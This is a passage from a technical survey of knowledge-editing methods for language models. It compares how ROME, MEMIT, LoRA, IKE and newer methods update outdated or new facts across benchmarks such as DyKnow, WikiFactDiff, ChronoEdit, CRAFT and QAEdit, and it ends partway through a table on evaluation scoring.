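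Huang and colleagues removed this problem by building HalluEditBench, which contains only facts that a given model gets wrong. They took 143,557 triples from Wikidata in September 2024 and dropped those with several valid objects, such as the countries that have diplomatic relations with Canada. They turned the remaining triples into questions, put them to each model and kept those it answered incorrectly, so accuracy before editing is 0%. This gave between 12,600 and 14,400 errors for each of Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, from which they sampled about 2,000 per model. For example, one question is about the chief scientist of OpenAI, where the outdated answer is Ilya Sutskever and the new one is Jakub Pachocki.

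FT-M fell from 100% on WikiData-recent to about 60% on Llama-2 and Mistral. Over all three models, the ranking from best to worst was generally:

1. GRACE
2. ICE, which simply puts the new fact in the prompt
3. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed
4. ROME
5. MEMIT
6. FT-M
7. FT-L

Five of these methods also appear in the WikiData-recent comparison, where FT-M and LoRA tied for first. LoRA, ROME, MEMIT and FT-L kept the same order, so only FT-M changed position relative to the other four. The other change is that the top two methods here don't alter the original weights. In *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models*, a slightly different version of ICE scored only 60.7% on WikiData-recent.

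GRACE ranked first, but that means little in practice because models edited with it did worse than unedited ones when the questions took another form, such as a paraphrase or multiple choice.

Prior knowledge doesn't explain FT-M's drop in score, because a method that scores 100% on WikiData-recent has corrected every answer that was wrong at the start. The two tests must also differ in their facts, questions or scoring.

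Whether a fact is "already known" to a model is also less clear-cut than a filter suggests. Before editing, the models failed every main question in HalluEditBench but answered some rephrased versions correctly. They also got some multi-step questions right without being able to answer the first step, perhaps because they had memorized the final answer. Most editing methods lowered scores on the multi-step questions, and only ICE raised them, by a small amount.

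### The old fact stays true of the past

When Joe Biden succeeded Donald Trump in January 2021, the answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" changed, but the answer to "Who was president in 2018?" stayed the same. An edit that updates a real fact has to preserve such earlier answers. A counterfactual edit, such as one that moves the Eiffel Tower to another city, has no earlier answers to preserve because the change never happened.

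Yin, Jiang and colleagues built the test set AToKe in *History Matters* (2023) to measure what happens to the older answer after an edit. They took chains of dated facts from YAGO, a knowledge base drawn largely from Wikipedia, and found the latest fact in each chain that GPT-J could recall. Then they edited in the next fact and asked the model about both periods. To keep the set usable for later models, they added an invented future fact to the end of each chain, so not all of AToKe's facts are real.

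After a single ROME edit, GPT-J gave the new fact for the new period in 99.99% of cases, but the old fact for the old period in only 2.4%. The latter figure fell to 1.6% when the question used relative wording, such as who held the office in the previous term. After several successive edits to the same chain of facts, GPT-J correctly answered only 0.3% of questions about earlier periods.

A likely explanation is that ROME and MEMIT take their key from the last token of the subject. In "The president of the United States in 2018 was", the date comes after that token, so the key is the same for every year, and the edited layer returns the new value whatever the date. Later layers could in principle combine that value with the year, but the methods optimize the value only to produce the new answer, not to preserve the old one.

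The 2.4% probably overstates the loss, though. *Multi-granularity Temporal Knowledge Editing over Large Language Models* (Zhao, Pang et al., 2026) applied a strict filter to AToKe, keeping an item only if GPT-J correctly answered several differently worded questions about the old fact and got every question about the new fact wrong. Of 8,819 single-edit items, 144 passed. In the rest, GPT-J didn't reliably know the old fact, so there was less to forget, or could already answer at least one question about the new one. Another weakness of AToKe is that 83% of its items concern a single relation, the team a player plays for.

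MTKE, the replacement dataset from Zhao and colleagues, covers 44 relations and gives the date of each fact to the year, month or day. The finer dates matter when an office changes holders mid-year. Trump's second term began on 20 January 2025, so "Who was president in 2025?" has two correct answers, and a model needs the day to choose between them. After the same filter, 829 items remained for GPT-J. The old and new facts have dates of equal precision in 467 of these items and of different precision in 362.

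GPT-J had been shown to know the old fact for each of these items, yet it still lost most of them. Zhao and colleagues also tested the editing methods with METO, a remedy proposed by Yin and colleagues that edits in both the old and new facts with their dates and trains the model to supply the dates. On AToKe, METO had raised MEMIT's score on historical facts from 2.2% to 30.3%, while accuracy on the current fact fell from 99.7% to 86.4%. On MTKE, even with METO, the edited models answered between 19% and 30% of the historical questions correctly.

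SPIKE, a method that Zhao and colleagues designed for this task, reached 85.0% on history when the dates had equal precision and 80.7% when they didn't. SPIKE stores each change in a table and applies it only if the subject, date and relation of a question match. Otherwise the original model answers, and the filter guarantees that the original model can answer the history questions correctly. SPIKE was less accurate than ROME with METO on current facts, scoring 84.4% and 75.7% compared with 91.2% and 92.3%.

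Real updates are harder than synthetic ones for any method that overwrites the old fact, because the old fact is still the right answer to questions about the past. The standard tests don't measure this because they use paraphrases of the edit and unrelated questions, and a question about an earlier year, such as 2018, is neither.

### One event changes many facts

When one real fact changes, others usually change with it. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Event-level Knowledge Editing*, illustrate this with an invented transfer of Lionel Messi from Inter Miami to Inter Milan. His club, league and place of work all change. Inter Miami loses its captain, and nobody knows yet who will replace him. Ticket sales in Milan will probably rise.

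An editor that works on triples needs someone to list all these consequences first. In the test set ELKEN, the edit is instead a sentence describing the event, and the model has to infer the consequences. ELKEN has 1,515 events, 6,449 questions about facts and 10,150 about likely trends. For the factual questions, annotators marked which relations each of 16 event types affects.

Peng and colleagues left out ROME and MEMIT, which need a triple as input. Even in the easiest condition, with the right event in the prompt, GPT-4 answered 73.5% of the factual questions correctly and got every question right for only 39.0% of the events. Three smaller models fine-tuned on the event descriptions answered fewer than 5% of the factual questions correctly.

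Missing background knowledge explains only part of this. To say which league Messi now plays in, for example, a model has to know that Inter Milan plays in Serie A. GPT-3.5 answered 76% of the questions that needed no background knowledge but only 23% of those that did, even though it could recall 82% of the background facts required. It often failed to connect facts it knew to the event.

In 2026 Ren and colleagues extended the test to methods that change weights by breaking each ELKEN event into several pairs of prompts and answers. Most of these methods did poorly after a single event and failed almost completely after a sequence of events. AlphaEdit also deteriorated, although its scores had stayed fairly stable on separate triples. SCR, which retrieves stored text into the prompt and does not change the model, did best in nearly all settings.

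ELKEN's events are counterfactual, so these results show the effect of linked changes, not of real facts. Synthetic edits also have consequences: moving Gazi University from Ankara to Glasgow would change its country, but CounterFact's efficacy score doesn't measure that. A real update is harder because users will ask about its consequences.

### News arrives as text

ROME can't use a news report until it has been converted into a triple. In *AKEW*, Wu, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested how much this step matters by giving editing methods the same update in three forms: a clean triple, a paragraph of text, and a set of triples that ChatGPT had extracted from the paragraph.

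Wu and colleagues collected real updates in a set called WikiUpdate. They searched a September 2023 copy of Wikidata for relations whose object had changed since April 2021, such as the British head of government, and used the opening paragraphs of the matching Wikipedia pages as text. For comparison, they used CounterFact, with paragraphs that ChatGPT wrote to fit its false facts. The table shows the percentage of edits that succeeded when made one at a time.

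| Method and model | CounterFact, triple | WikiUpdate, triple | WikiUpdate, text | WikiUpdate, extracted triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT-J | 99.6 | 99.6 | not possible | 2.3 |
| LoRA, GPT-J | 86.0 | 91.5 | 5.2 | 4.2 |
| IKE, GPT-J | 89.6 | 99.1 | 76.1 | 29.4 |
| ROME, Mistral 7B | 76.0 | 24.0 | not possible | 0.4 |
| LoRA, Mistral 7B | 90.9 | 25.9 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| IKE, Mistral 7B | 95.2 | 100.0 | 92.3 | 27.0 |

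Methods that change or add weights do clearly worse when edits come as text instead of triples. LoRA's score on GPT-J drops from 91.5% to 5.2%. A paragraph about a politician contains a birth date, a party and a career, and the training objective doesn't distinguish new facts from old ones. IKE does much better because the model has the paragraph in its prompt when it answers. But if IKE first has to retrieve the right paragraph from all the stored ones, its score on GPT-J falls from 76.1% to 62.0%.

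ROME still performs poorly when given extracted triples. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the number of related triples each paragraph yields, but the direction of the triples may matter just as much. In their example, the extracted triple is (Rishi Sunak, has served as, Prime Minister of the United Kingdom), while the test question asks who heads the government of the United Kingdom. Since ROME's edits don't work in reverse, an edit stored under the key for Sunak would not help with a question about the United Kingdom, even if the extraction were perfect. On CounterFact, where each paragraph describes the edited triple itself, ROME on GPT-J did somewhat better with extracted triples, at 16.7%.

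The two columns for clean triples complicate the claim that real facts are no harder than synthetic edits. ROME shows no gap on GPT-J, but on Mistral its score falls from 76.0% on synthetic edits to 24.0% on real facts. Wu and colleagues believe that Mistral's training data extends beyond April 2021 and may include some of the updates, which would be expected to raise its score on real facts. IKE reached 100% on Mistral with the same real facts, so the questions are answerable, and the problem lies in how particular editors work on that model.

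### Replacing, inserting and deleting

Replacement swaps one object for another. Insertion adds a fact where the model had none, such as the chief executive of a newly founded company. Deletion removes a fact without replacing it, as with Inter Miami's captain. A single player's transfer can require all three, but zsRE and CounterFact only test whether the model gives a specified new object.

Insertion should be the easier of the two neglected operations in one respect, because no old answer competes with the new one. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* offers some support for this. In its error analysis, the most common failure overall on zsRE was an answer that mixed parts of the new object with remnants of the old. But a model whose training data never mentioned a company has little other information about it, so it has less to use when a question requires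 a further reasoning step.

The same study classifies WikiData-recent as insertion, but Llama-2 scored 47.4% on it before editing, so the label doesn't always fit. Whether an edit inserts or replaces knowledge depends on the model as well as the fact, and for many of these facts neither was necessary for Llama-2.

Deleting a fact is harder than replacing it, because ROME searches for a value that makes a chosen new answer more likely, and a deletion has no new answer. Researchers therefore usually train the model to say that it doesn't know. This is still a replacement, and the old fact may remain in the weights.

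*A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* tested editing methods on Sanitation, a set of private details, such as a person's address, that the model should stop giving out. ROME made the model refuse in 85.0% of cases, but only 50.3% of the answers that should have stayed the same did so. MEMIT preserved 67.5% of those answers but made the model refuse in only 48.8% of cases. SERAC preserved all of them but never made the model refuse.

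Putting the update in the prompt doesn't solve the problem either. In ELKEN, 797 of the 2,171 factual test questions have "unknown" as the correct answer after the event. GPT-4 got 63.6% of these right, compared with 79.9% of the questions with a definite answer. GPT-J got 28.2% and 63.9%. Of the six models, only GPT-3.5 did better on the "unknown" questions.

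## How well do editors correct facts that have gone out of date?

ROME's score on real-world changes ranges from 0% to 99.7%, depending on the study and the model. The low scores come from *DyKnow* (Mousavi, Alghisi and Riccardi, 2024), which found outdated facts in four models, edited those facts and asked the models again. The 99.7% comes from *WikiFactDiff* (Ammar Khodja, Béchet and colleagues, 2024), which used about ten thousand real replacements from Wikidata. Both studies tested ROME on GPT-J, where *DyKnow* reports a score of 11%, so the choice of model can't explain the gap.

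### Finding the outdated answers

Mousavi and colleagues started with 130 facts that change over time: 78 about the heads of state and government of 47 countries, 28 about the teams of 28 athletes, and 24 about 23 companies and other organizations, mostly who runs them. They deliberately chose prominent subjects, such as the largest economies and the companies with the highest revenue. Models learn more about subjects that appear often in their training data, so a wrong answer about a prominent subject is more likely to be out of date than to mean the model never learned the fact.

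They prompted the models for each fact in three wordings, such as "Cristiano Ronaldo is currently playing for" and "The current football club of Cristiano Ronaldo is". They then compared the answers with Wikidata as it stood on 18 December 2023. Wikidata keeps former values with their start and end dates, so they could distinguish outdated answers from ones that were never correct. For Ronaldo, Al-Nassr was correct, Juventus and Real Madrid were outdated, and the Los Angeles Lakers would have counted as irrelevant. Anyone can repeat the test against a newer copy of Wikidata.

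The scoring was generous, since a model got credit for a fact if any of the three wordings produced the current answer. A fact counted as outdated only if no wording produced the current answer and at least one produced a former answer. By this rule, GPT-J was correct on 41% of the facts and outdated on 46%. GPT-4, the best of the 24 models tested, was correct on 80% and outdated on 13%. GPT-J's share of correct answers drops to 29% when averaged over the three wordings. It gave the same answer to all three wordings for only a quarter of the facts.

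The facts chosen for editing are only those for which the model gave an old answer and never the current one. As in HalluEditBench, an editor therefore gets no credit for what the model already knew, which makes the test cleaner than most.

### Four editors on four models

The editing test covered GPT-2 XL, GPT-J, Llama-2-Chat 7B and Mistral-Instruct 7B, each with its own list of 41 to 60 outdated facts. ROME made its edits one after another without restoring the weights between edits, and MEMIT made all of them in one batch. SERAC kept the new facts in a separate memory. IKE received the right fact in the prompt for every question. Mousavi and colleagues themselves call this unrealistic because a deployed system would first have to find that fact.

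The main score is the harmonic mean of success on the edited prompt and success under paraphrase, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. The table gives this score as a percentage, with the paraphrase score in brackets.

| Model | Outdated facts | ROME | MEMIT | SERAC | IKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 54 | 17 (12) | 33 (25) | 4 (3) | 49 (39) |
| GPT-J | 60 | 11 (10) | 83 (71) | 0 (0) | 97 (95) |
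| Llama-2-Chat 7B | 48 | 4 (3) | 77 (72) | 36 (27) | 18 (17) |
| Mistral-Instruct 7B | 41 | 0 (0) | 0 (0) | no score | 92 (86) |

No method does well on all four models. MEMIT is good on two of them, and IKE is excellent on two but gets only 18% on Llama-2-Chat. That low score is odd, because IKE puts the correct answer in the model's prompt and so doesn't have to change a stored fact.

Both weight-editing methods broke Mistral-Instruct, which then produced only special tokens, the control symbols that mark things like the end of a text. The questions were answerable, since IKE scored 92% on the same facts. The settings are one possible cause, because the researchers used EasyEdit's defaults for the base version of Mistral, not the Instruct version.

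The two numbers in each cell also reveal the score on the edited prompt itself. If $H$ is the harmonic mean and $P$ the paraphrase score, the score on the edited prompt is

$$E = \frac{HP}{2P - H}.$$

For MEMIT on GPT-J this gives $83 \times 71 / (142 - 83)$, or almost 100%. So MEMIT corrected almost every outdated answer when prompted with the edit's wording, and nearly all of the shortfall comes from paraphrases. The same calculation gives about 83% for Llama-2-Chat and about half for GPT-2 XL.

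Mousavi and colleagues also varied the number of edits on GPT-2 XL and Llama-2-Chat, applying a quarter, half, three quarters and then all of them. ROME's score fell sharply on both models as edits accumulated. MEMIT's score stayed fairly stable, and rose gradually on GPT-2 XL. SERAC's score stayed low on GPT-2 XL and declined on Llama-2-Chat. No test used more than 54 edits, which is far fewer than keeping a model up to date would require.

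### How firm are these percentages?

The samples are small. If MEMIT's 77% on Llama-2-Chat is treated as a share of 48 facts, its 95% confidence interval is roughly 63% to 87%. The interval for the 83% on GPT-J is roughly 72% to 91%, so the difference between these two models could easily be chance. The 33% on GPT-2 XL, with an interval of about 22% to 47%, is clearly lower than both.

Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since they assume that each fact succeeds or fails independently. All the edits are made to the same weights, so one harmful edit can spoil many answers at once. Each model also had a different set of outdated facts to correct.

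A larger problem is that Mousavi and colleagues did not also edit invented facts into the same four models with the same settings. ROME might have scored just as badly on those, so the study can't show whether real facts are harder to edit. The study also measured only whether the new answers appeared, not whether answers to unrelated questions changed, so MEMIT's good result on GPT-J covers only part of what an editor has to do.

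### The same method at 99.7%

Ammar Khodja and colleagues compared two copies of Wikidata, from 4 January 2021 and 27 February 2023, and labelled each fact as new, obsolete or static. GPT-J's training text, the Pile, was collected before the first date, so it can't have contained the new facts. Of the 327,688 updates, they kept only those that replace exactly one object with another, and only one in 14 population changes, which would otherwise have dominated. This left 10,412 replacements over 157 relations, compared with 34 relations in CounterFact.

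After each edit, they checked whether the model gave the new object a higher probability than the old one, the same test as on CounterFact. The table shows how many edits passed and by how many percentage points, on average, the new object's probability exceeded the old one's.

| Method, GPT-J | Passed, edited prompt (%) | Average lead | Passed, paraphrase (%) | Average lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
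| No edit | 44.6 | −1.4 | 44.4 | −1.3 |
| ROME | 99.7 | 95.5 | 98.0 | 59.5 |
| MEMIT | 99.5 | 87.4 | 94.4 | 42.1 |
| MEND | 99.4 | 64.5 | 96.5 | 28.8 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 99.6 | 45.9 | 99.5 | 45.7 |
| New fact placed before the prompt | 98.9 | 58.6 | 93.3 | 30.8 |

The methods have similar pass rates. Plain fine-tuning has one of the highest, but its fluency score fell from 5.2 to 0.6, so the model could no longer write fluently. The leads are more informative, and ROME's are within about three points of those it had with false facts on GPT-2 XL. ROME also did little damage to facts about similar subjects, lowering the probability of the correct answer by 0.6 percentage points on average.

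Ammar Khodja and colleagues conclude that editors do equally well on realistic and unrealistic updates. They compared their results with published ones on CounterFact rather than running both sets themselves, but the results agree closely enough to be persuasive for single edits on GPT-J.

### Why ROME gets 11% in one study and 99.7% in the other

| On GPT-J | Mousavi and colleagues | Ammar Khodja and colleagues |
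|---|---|---|
| Facts | 60 that the model had out of date | 10,412 replacements, whether or not the model knew the old fact |
| Edits tested together | 60 | 1 |
| Main score | harmonic mean of edited prompt and paraphrase | new object more probable than the old |
| ROME | 11% | 99.7% |
| MEMIT | 83% | 99.5% |

On the same 60 facts, with the same model and scoring, MEMIT reached almost 100% on the edited prompt, which matches its 99.5% in the other study. So the facts were not too hard to edit, and the scoring was not too strict to pass. The difference was that ROME's 60 edits were made one after another instead of in one batch, which probably explains its worse results. The scaling test supports this explanation, because ROME got worse with every added group of edits.

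Sequential editing may not fully explain the 11% score after 60 edits. In Fang and colleagues' test on zsRE, ROME still scored 56.4% on GPT-J after more than thirty times as many sequential edits. Even allowing for prior knowledge in that score, 11% is surprisingly low.

Mousavi and colleagues' scoring could have made the damage look larger than the other study's scoring would have. They take their measure from the ROME and MEMIT papers but describe it as the proportion of correctly edited responses, which suggests that the model had to produce the new answer. A badly damaged model would fail that test almost every time, but it could still pass about half the time by chance if it only had to rank two answers.

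The two sets of facts also differ in how strongly the model favored the old answer before editing. In WikiFactDiff, the old object scored only 1.4 points higher than the new one, and the unedited model already ranked the new one higher in 44.6% of cases. Many of the objects are numbers. One edit changes Japan's population from 125.96 million to 125.44 million, and GPT-J has little basis for ranking either figure higher. For most of these edits, the model hardly favored the outdated answer to begin with. In the other study, the model gave the old answer before editing.

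### A larger test, and a case for fine-tuning

*Time Sensitive Knowledge Editing through Efficient Finetuning* (Ge and colleagues, 2024) introduced ChronoEdit, a set of about 15,000 dated changes from Apple's knowledge graph. All the new facts became true after 1 January 2022. For example, Oliver Blume replaced Herbert Diess as chief executive of Volkswagen in September 2022. The set covers 13 relations and includes both replacements and additions.

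Ge and colleagues compared methods on LLaMA-7B using 1,388 replacements from seven relations, including chief executives, head coaches and heads of government. To count as correct, the model's answer had to match the new one exactly.

| Method, LLaMA-7B | Edited fact (%) | Paraphrase (%) | GPU time (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 84.7 | 71.8 | 8,147 |
| LoRA, attention layers only | 43.7 | 45.0 | 1,882 |
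| LoRA, feed-forward layers only | 98.8 | 97.0 | 1,389 |
| LoRA, both | 99.0 | 97.3 | 2,356 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 99.0 | 98.9 | 5,604 |

ROME reached 38.8% under paraphrase and took 6,540 seconds.

MEMIT's two scores have a harmonic mean of 77.7%, close to the 77% that the smaller study found for MEMIT on Llama-2-Chat. The models, facts and exact prompts differ, so some of this agreement must be luck. Still, the smaller study's result, based on 48 facts, seems much more reliable because a test of 1,388 facts on a related model produced a similar one. For MEMIT on 7-billion-parameter Llama models, a success rate between 70% and 85% on real changes seems a fair estimate.

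The ROME figure is less reliable because the settings Ge and colleagues list for it, EasyEdit's defaults, turn off the covariance adjustment. This amounts to using the identity matrix for $C$. MEMIT ran with the adjustment on.

LoRA's lead is large, but it also received more training per fact. Ge and colleagues trained it for ten passes over the data, with each change written both as a question ("Who is the current chief executive officer of Volkswagen Group?") and as an instruction to update a statement about Diess. ROME and MEMIT use a single prompt per fact. The result also depends on where LoRA is applied. When restricted to the attention layers, it scored 43.7% on LLaMA-7B but 98.9% on Falcon-7B and 99.2% on Mistral-7B. The Mistral result shows that a base Mistral model can store real updates in its weights. In Wu and colleagues' test, LoRA made only 25.9% of real changes successfully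 on Mistral, so the training recipe matters a great deal.

Fine-tuning also helped more with inference than ROME or MEMIT did. Ge and colleagues tested this on MQuAKE-T, the older set of real changes, using questions that need two to four steps of reasoning. Models edited with ROME answered 38.5% correctly and those edited with MEMIT 39.3%, compared with 62.6% for LoRA and 72.5% for ordinary fine-tuning of a few layers.

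LoRA's effect on the rest of the model is less clear. On questions about facts that don't change over time, LoRA scored 54.1 on a measure of word overlap, better than the 45.3 for fine-tuning all the weights. But Ge and colleagues don't report this score for ROME or MEMIT, and without the unedited model's score for comparison, we can't tell whether LoRA did slight damage or a lot.

On the full set, LoRA scored about the same on additions (94.9%) as on replacements (95.0%). Fine-tuning the last five feed-forward layers scored 81.5% on replacements but 58.4% on additions. Most of that drop came from facts about team membership, where many of the players were probably rare in the training data.

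### Facts that no model has seen

Test sets of real changes go out of date quickly because newer models learn the changes in training. In *Aligning Language Models with Real-time Knowledge Editing*, Tang, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five unedited models on several test sets. The models answered between 35% and 76% of the MQuAKE-T questions correctly.

Their own dataset, CRAFT, avoids this by using figures that are published on a regular schedule. It contains 4,468 monthly statistics from China's National Bureau of Statistics, from July 2024 to June 2025, and 7,800 entries from the annual accounts of 390 listed Chinese companies. None of the five models got more than 1.8% of these right. Scripts can update the dataset as new figures come out.

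CRAFT's facts come in pairs, and some of its questions require combining both facts in a pair. For example, after an editor inserts a company's total assets (2 million) and total liabilities (1 million), the model should be able to work out that the company's debt ratio is 0.5. Other questions use a different name for the same indicator, and a separate set of general comprehension questions tests whether unrelated answers stay the same.

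Tang and colleagues applied the edits in sequence and tested at the end. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, in percent.

| Method | Edit success, statistics | Edit success, company accounts | Unrelated answers unchanged, statistics | Questions combining two edits, statistics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 21.6 | 4.3 | 12.2 | 13.7 |
| LoRA | 47.9 | 44.2 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| WISE | 47.5 | 32.7 | 81.0 | 41.3 |
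| IKE | 99.8 | 100.0 | 11.2 | 43.0 |
| LTE | 97.9 | 80.7 | 12.6 | 68.6 |
| KEDAS | 99.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 81.2 |

LTE fine-tunes a model once to make good use of edits that appear in its prompt, and then retrieves the edits as needed. KEDAS, the method that Tang and colleagues propose, builds on it in several steps:

1. It trains a LoRA adapter once, so that the model learns to answer from edits in the prompt.
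2. It stores each new fact in three forms: as a question with its answer, as a statement, and as a statement using another name for the key term.
3. For each question it retrieves eight candidates, and a small classifier removes those that aren't relevant.
4. If any remain, the model answers with up to three of them in the prompt and the adapter switched on. If none remain, the original model answers as if nothing had happened.

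The classifier and the switch keep the unrelated answers from changing. Without the classifier, the share that stayed the same fell from 100% to 11.4%, while edit success didn't change.

KEDAS has an advantage on CRAFT because its adapter and classifier were both trained on other entries from that dataset. It was weaker on the company accounts, where it kept only 62.5% of answers unchanged on a stricter locality test that involves time. On WikiData-recent, its locality was 73.9%.

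Even the low scores in the table probably overstate how well the methods work. LoRA's 47.93% doesn't correspond to a whole number of correct answers out of 500 or 1,000, so the scoring must give partial credit, presumably for getting some of an answer's digits right. A figure for a company's total assets is of little use if it is only partly correct. EREN, a prompting method that mostly left the model's answers unchanged, still scored 22.1% on the statistics, so ROME's 21.6% may mean that it inserted almost none of the new facts.

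The order of training probably explains why LoRA fell from 99% on ChronoEdit to 48% here. Ge and colleagues trained on all the changes together, repeatedly, while in CRAFT, LoRA was trained on the edits one at a time, without returning to earlier ones.

CRAFT provides little evidence about correcting old beliefs. Its figures are dated, so the debt ratio for 2024 doesn't replace the one for 2023, and the models had learned neither. Separately, Tang and colleagues ran something close to the missing control, making sequential edits to the same Llama model from WikiData-recent and from its counterfactual counterpart. All five methods they tested did better on the real facts. WISE scored 68.8% on recent facts and 47.1% on false ones, IKE 97.4% and 91.3%, and KEDAS 99.8% and 98.3%. Prior knowledge probably helped with the recent facts, but there is no sign that being real made them harder to edit.

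### New events and new names

Only 10% of the updates that Ammar Khodja and colleagues collected replace one object with another, while 41% concern subjects that didn't exist at the earlier date, such as ChatGPT. They left the updates about new subjects out of their editing test because the methods of the time handled only replacement.

*Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (Zheng, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tests this kind of update with ParallelEvents, a set of 41 fictional events between 2030 and 2035, including a football World Cup, a British general election and Typhoon Kael, which hits Japan. No current model can have read about these events. Language models generated them from the structure of real events in Wikidata, and people spent about 350 hours checking them for consistency.

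The facts are invented, but a typhoon in 2032 contradicts nothing the model has learned, and in that respect it resembles real news more than CounterFact's edits do. CounterFact's false facts are about the present, so they conflict with much of what the model has learned. One edit moves Mozambique from Africa to Antarctica, although Mozambique and Africa appear together in 34,815 Wikipedia articles. When Zheng and colleagues put such edits in the prompt, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.9% of questions about related facts correctly.

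Researchers inserted 542 facts into Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and asked it 1,314 questions. Some require a single fact, some require linking about three facts, and some are about likely consequences, such as how a disaster affects insurance premiums. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Method | One fact | Chain of facts | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 6.7 | 4.9 | 13.4 |
| MEMIT | 11.0 | 5.1 | 12.9 |
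| WISE | 7.5 | 2.3 | 12.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| IKE, 32 retrieved facts | 95.5 | 44.0 | 41.4 |
| SYNAPSE | 87.5 | 44.2 | 84.3 |
| SYNAPSE, 10 retrieved facts | 98.5 | 54.8 | 76.9 |

The editing methods failed even at repeating a single fact, and the edited models' answers were often incoherent. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the many unfamiliar names, since these methods adjust a model's existing associations with a subject. This explanation is plausible, but they didn't test it by inserting the same number of facts about familiar subjects. The number of edits doesn't seem to matter much in this range, because ROME and MEMIT did about as badly with 150 facts. The settings came from earlier work on the same model, so a mismatch between model and settings is less likely here than with Mistral-Instruct.

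Retrieval can also fail. Several methods that look up stored facts step by step averaged only 17.1%, mainly because the model refused to answer 72.5% of the time, even when it had been given the relevant facts. IKE, which puts worked examples in the prompt, avoided most of these refusals on simple questions but not on questions about consequences.

Zheng and colleagues propose SYNAPSE, which is closer to a short extra round of training than to an edit. A stronger model, GPT-4.1, writes news articles about each event, 210 in total for the 542 facts, and the smaller model trains on them as ordinary text. GPT-4.1 then writes questions, each with a good answer that reasons step by step and a bad one that is outdated, invented or needlessly evasive. Further training makes the good answers more likely than the bad ones. Some questions have no known answer, and the good response to those is to say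 so. Half of the data in this second stage is general training data, included to protect the model's other abilities.

The protection mostly worked, as the Llama model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, fell only from 44.5% to 43.8%. SYNAPSE's overall accuracy on the new events was 73.7%, and it reached 64.9% on Olmo-3-7B and 79.1% on Gemma-3-4B. Fine-tuning on the same synthetic text and questions without the preference step did no better than IKE.

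SYNAPSE remained weak on exact numbers. Of the questions that IKE got right and SYNAPSE got wrong, about 64% asked for figures such as a typhoon's wind speed, and adding ten retrieved facts to the prompt fixed these errors. SYNAPSE is also slow for an editing method. For 542 facts, generating the text took 18 hours and training another 8 on two H100 graphics cards, whereas IKE can use a new fact as soon as it is stored. Zheng and colleagues inserted all the facts in a single round, so it is still unknown whether a second round would erase the facts from the first.

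## Does the drop come from the facts or from the way success is measured?

ROME corrected 97% of recent facts in one test and 11% of outdated ones in another, but the two tests differed in their facts, their scoring and the number of edits. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of the facts from the effect of the scoring. They scored each edit in two ways, using edits from two synthetic test sets and from QAEdit, a new set of real questions. On average, changing the scoring lowered results far more than switching to real questions did, although the difference is smaller for the editors that work best.

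### QAEdit: real questions that the model gets wrong

QAEdit combines 19,249 questions from three existing test sets. TriviaQA supplies 11,313 from trivia websites, SimpleQA supplies 4,326 short factual questions written for OpenAI, and Natural Questions supplies 3,610 that people typed into Google. Almost half are about art and culture or history and politics. GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of each question and identified its subject, which ROME and MEMIT need. One entry has the question "To whom was Grete Stern married?", the answer "Horacio Coppola" and the paraphrase "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?" Each entry also has an unrelated question from zsRE to test locality.

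Yang and colleagues edited each model only on questions it had answered incorrectly. This left 12,715 questions for Llama-2-7B-Chat, 10,213 for Mistral-7B and 10,467 for Llama-3-8B.

The facts in QAEdit are real, but most of them don't change over time. Examples are the winner of the first Nobel Prize in physics (Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen) and the location of the eye's cones (the retina). A wrong answer to such a question usually means the model never learned the fact or confused it with another. *DyKnow*, by contrast, tested answers that had once been correct. QAEdit therefore measures how well editors correct errors, which may be easier or harder than replacing an outdated answer.

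### Four parts of an evaluation

Anyone testing an edited model has to decide what the prompt looks like, how the model generates its answer, where the answer ends, and how to grade it. Yang and colleagues found that editing papers usually used the easier option for each.

| Part | Usual editing test | Realistic test |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | the question alone, as in the edit | an instruction to answer, then the question |
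| Generation | teacher forcing | the model continues from its own tokens |
| Truncation | cut to the length of the correct answer | ends at a stop signal, such as a full stop or line break |
| Metric | share of tokens that match | another language model judges the answer correct or incorrect |

GPT-4o-mini judges the responses in the realistic test. It receives the question, the correct answer and the edited model's full response, and is instructed to reject any response that contradicts the correct answer or repeats it several times. A response that repeats Röntgen's name three times still names the correct prizewinner, so some of the failures are faults of writing rather than of knowledge.

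### What teacher forcing hides

Suppose the correct answer is "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen" and each name is one token. Under teacher forcing, the scorer checks the model's first token and then supplies "Wilhelm", whatever the model predicted. It checks the second token and supplies "Conrad", then checks the third. A model that would have started with "Albert" can still earn two thirds of the credit by getting the other two tokens right, and "Röntgen" is easy to predict after "Wilhelm Conrad".

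If the model gets each token right 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, its average token match is 0.9. The chance that it gets the whole answer right is

$$0.9^3 = 0.729.$$

So a score of 90% can mean that only about 73% of the answers are fully correct, or 35% if the answers are ten tokens long.

Without teacher forcing, one mistake can also spoil the tokens that follow. In the worst case, every token after the first mistake is wrong, and the average token match for the three-token answer becomes

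$$\frac{0.9 + 0.9^2 + 0.9^3}{3} \approx 0.81.$$

This is still higher than 0.729, because the metric gives partial credit for answers that start correctly. A model that gets every token right under teacher forcing will also write the full answer on its own if it is given the same prompt and always writes its most likely token. Teacher forcing inflates scores by giving too much credit to partly wrong answers.

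### The same edits under both kinds of scoring

Yang and colleagues tested six methods: FT-M, MEND, ROME (corrected as R-ROME), MEMIT, GRACE and WISE. They made single edits, so the number of edits can't explain any difference in this comparison. The table gives averages over all six methods and the three models, excluding MEND on Llama-3, where it doesn't run.

| Average success (%) | zsRE | CounterFact | QAEdit |
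|---|---|---|---|
| Edited prompt, usual scoring | 95.6 | 96.5 | 95.6 |
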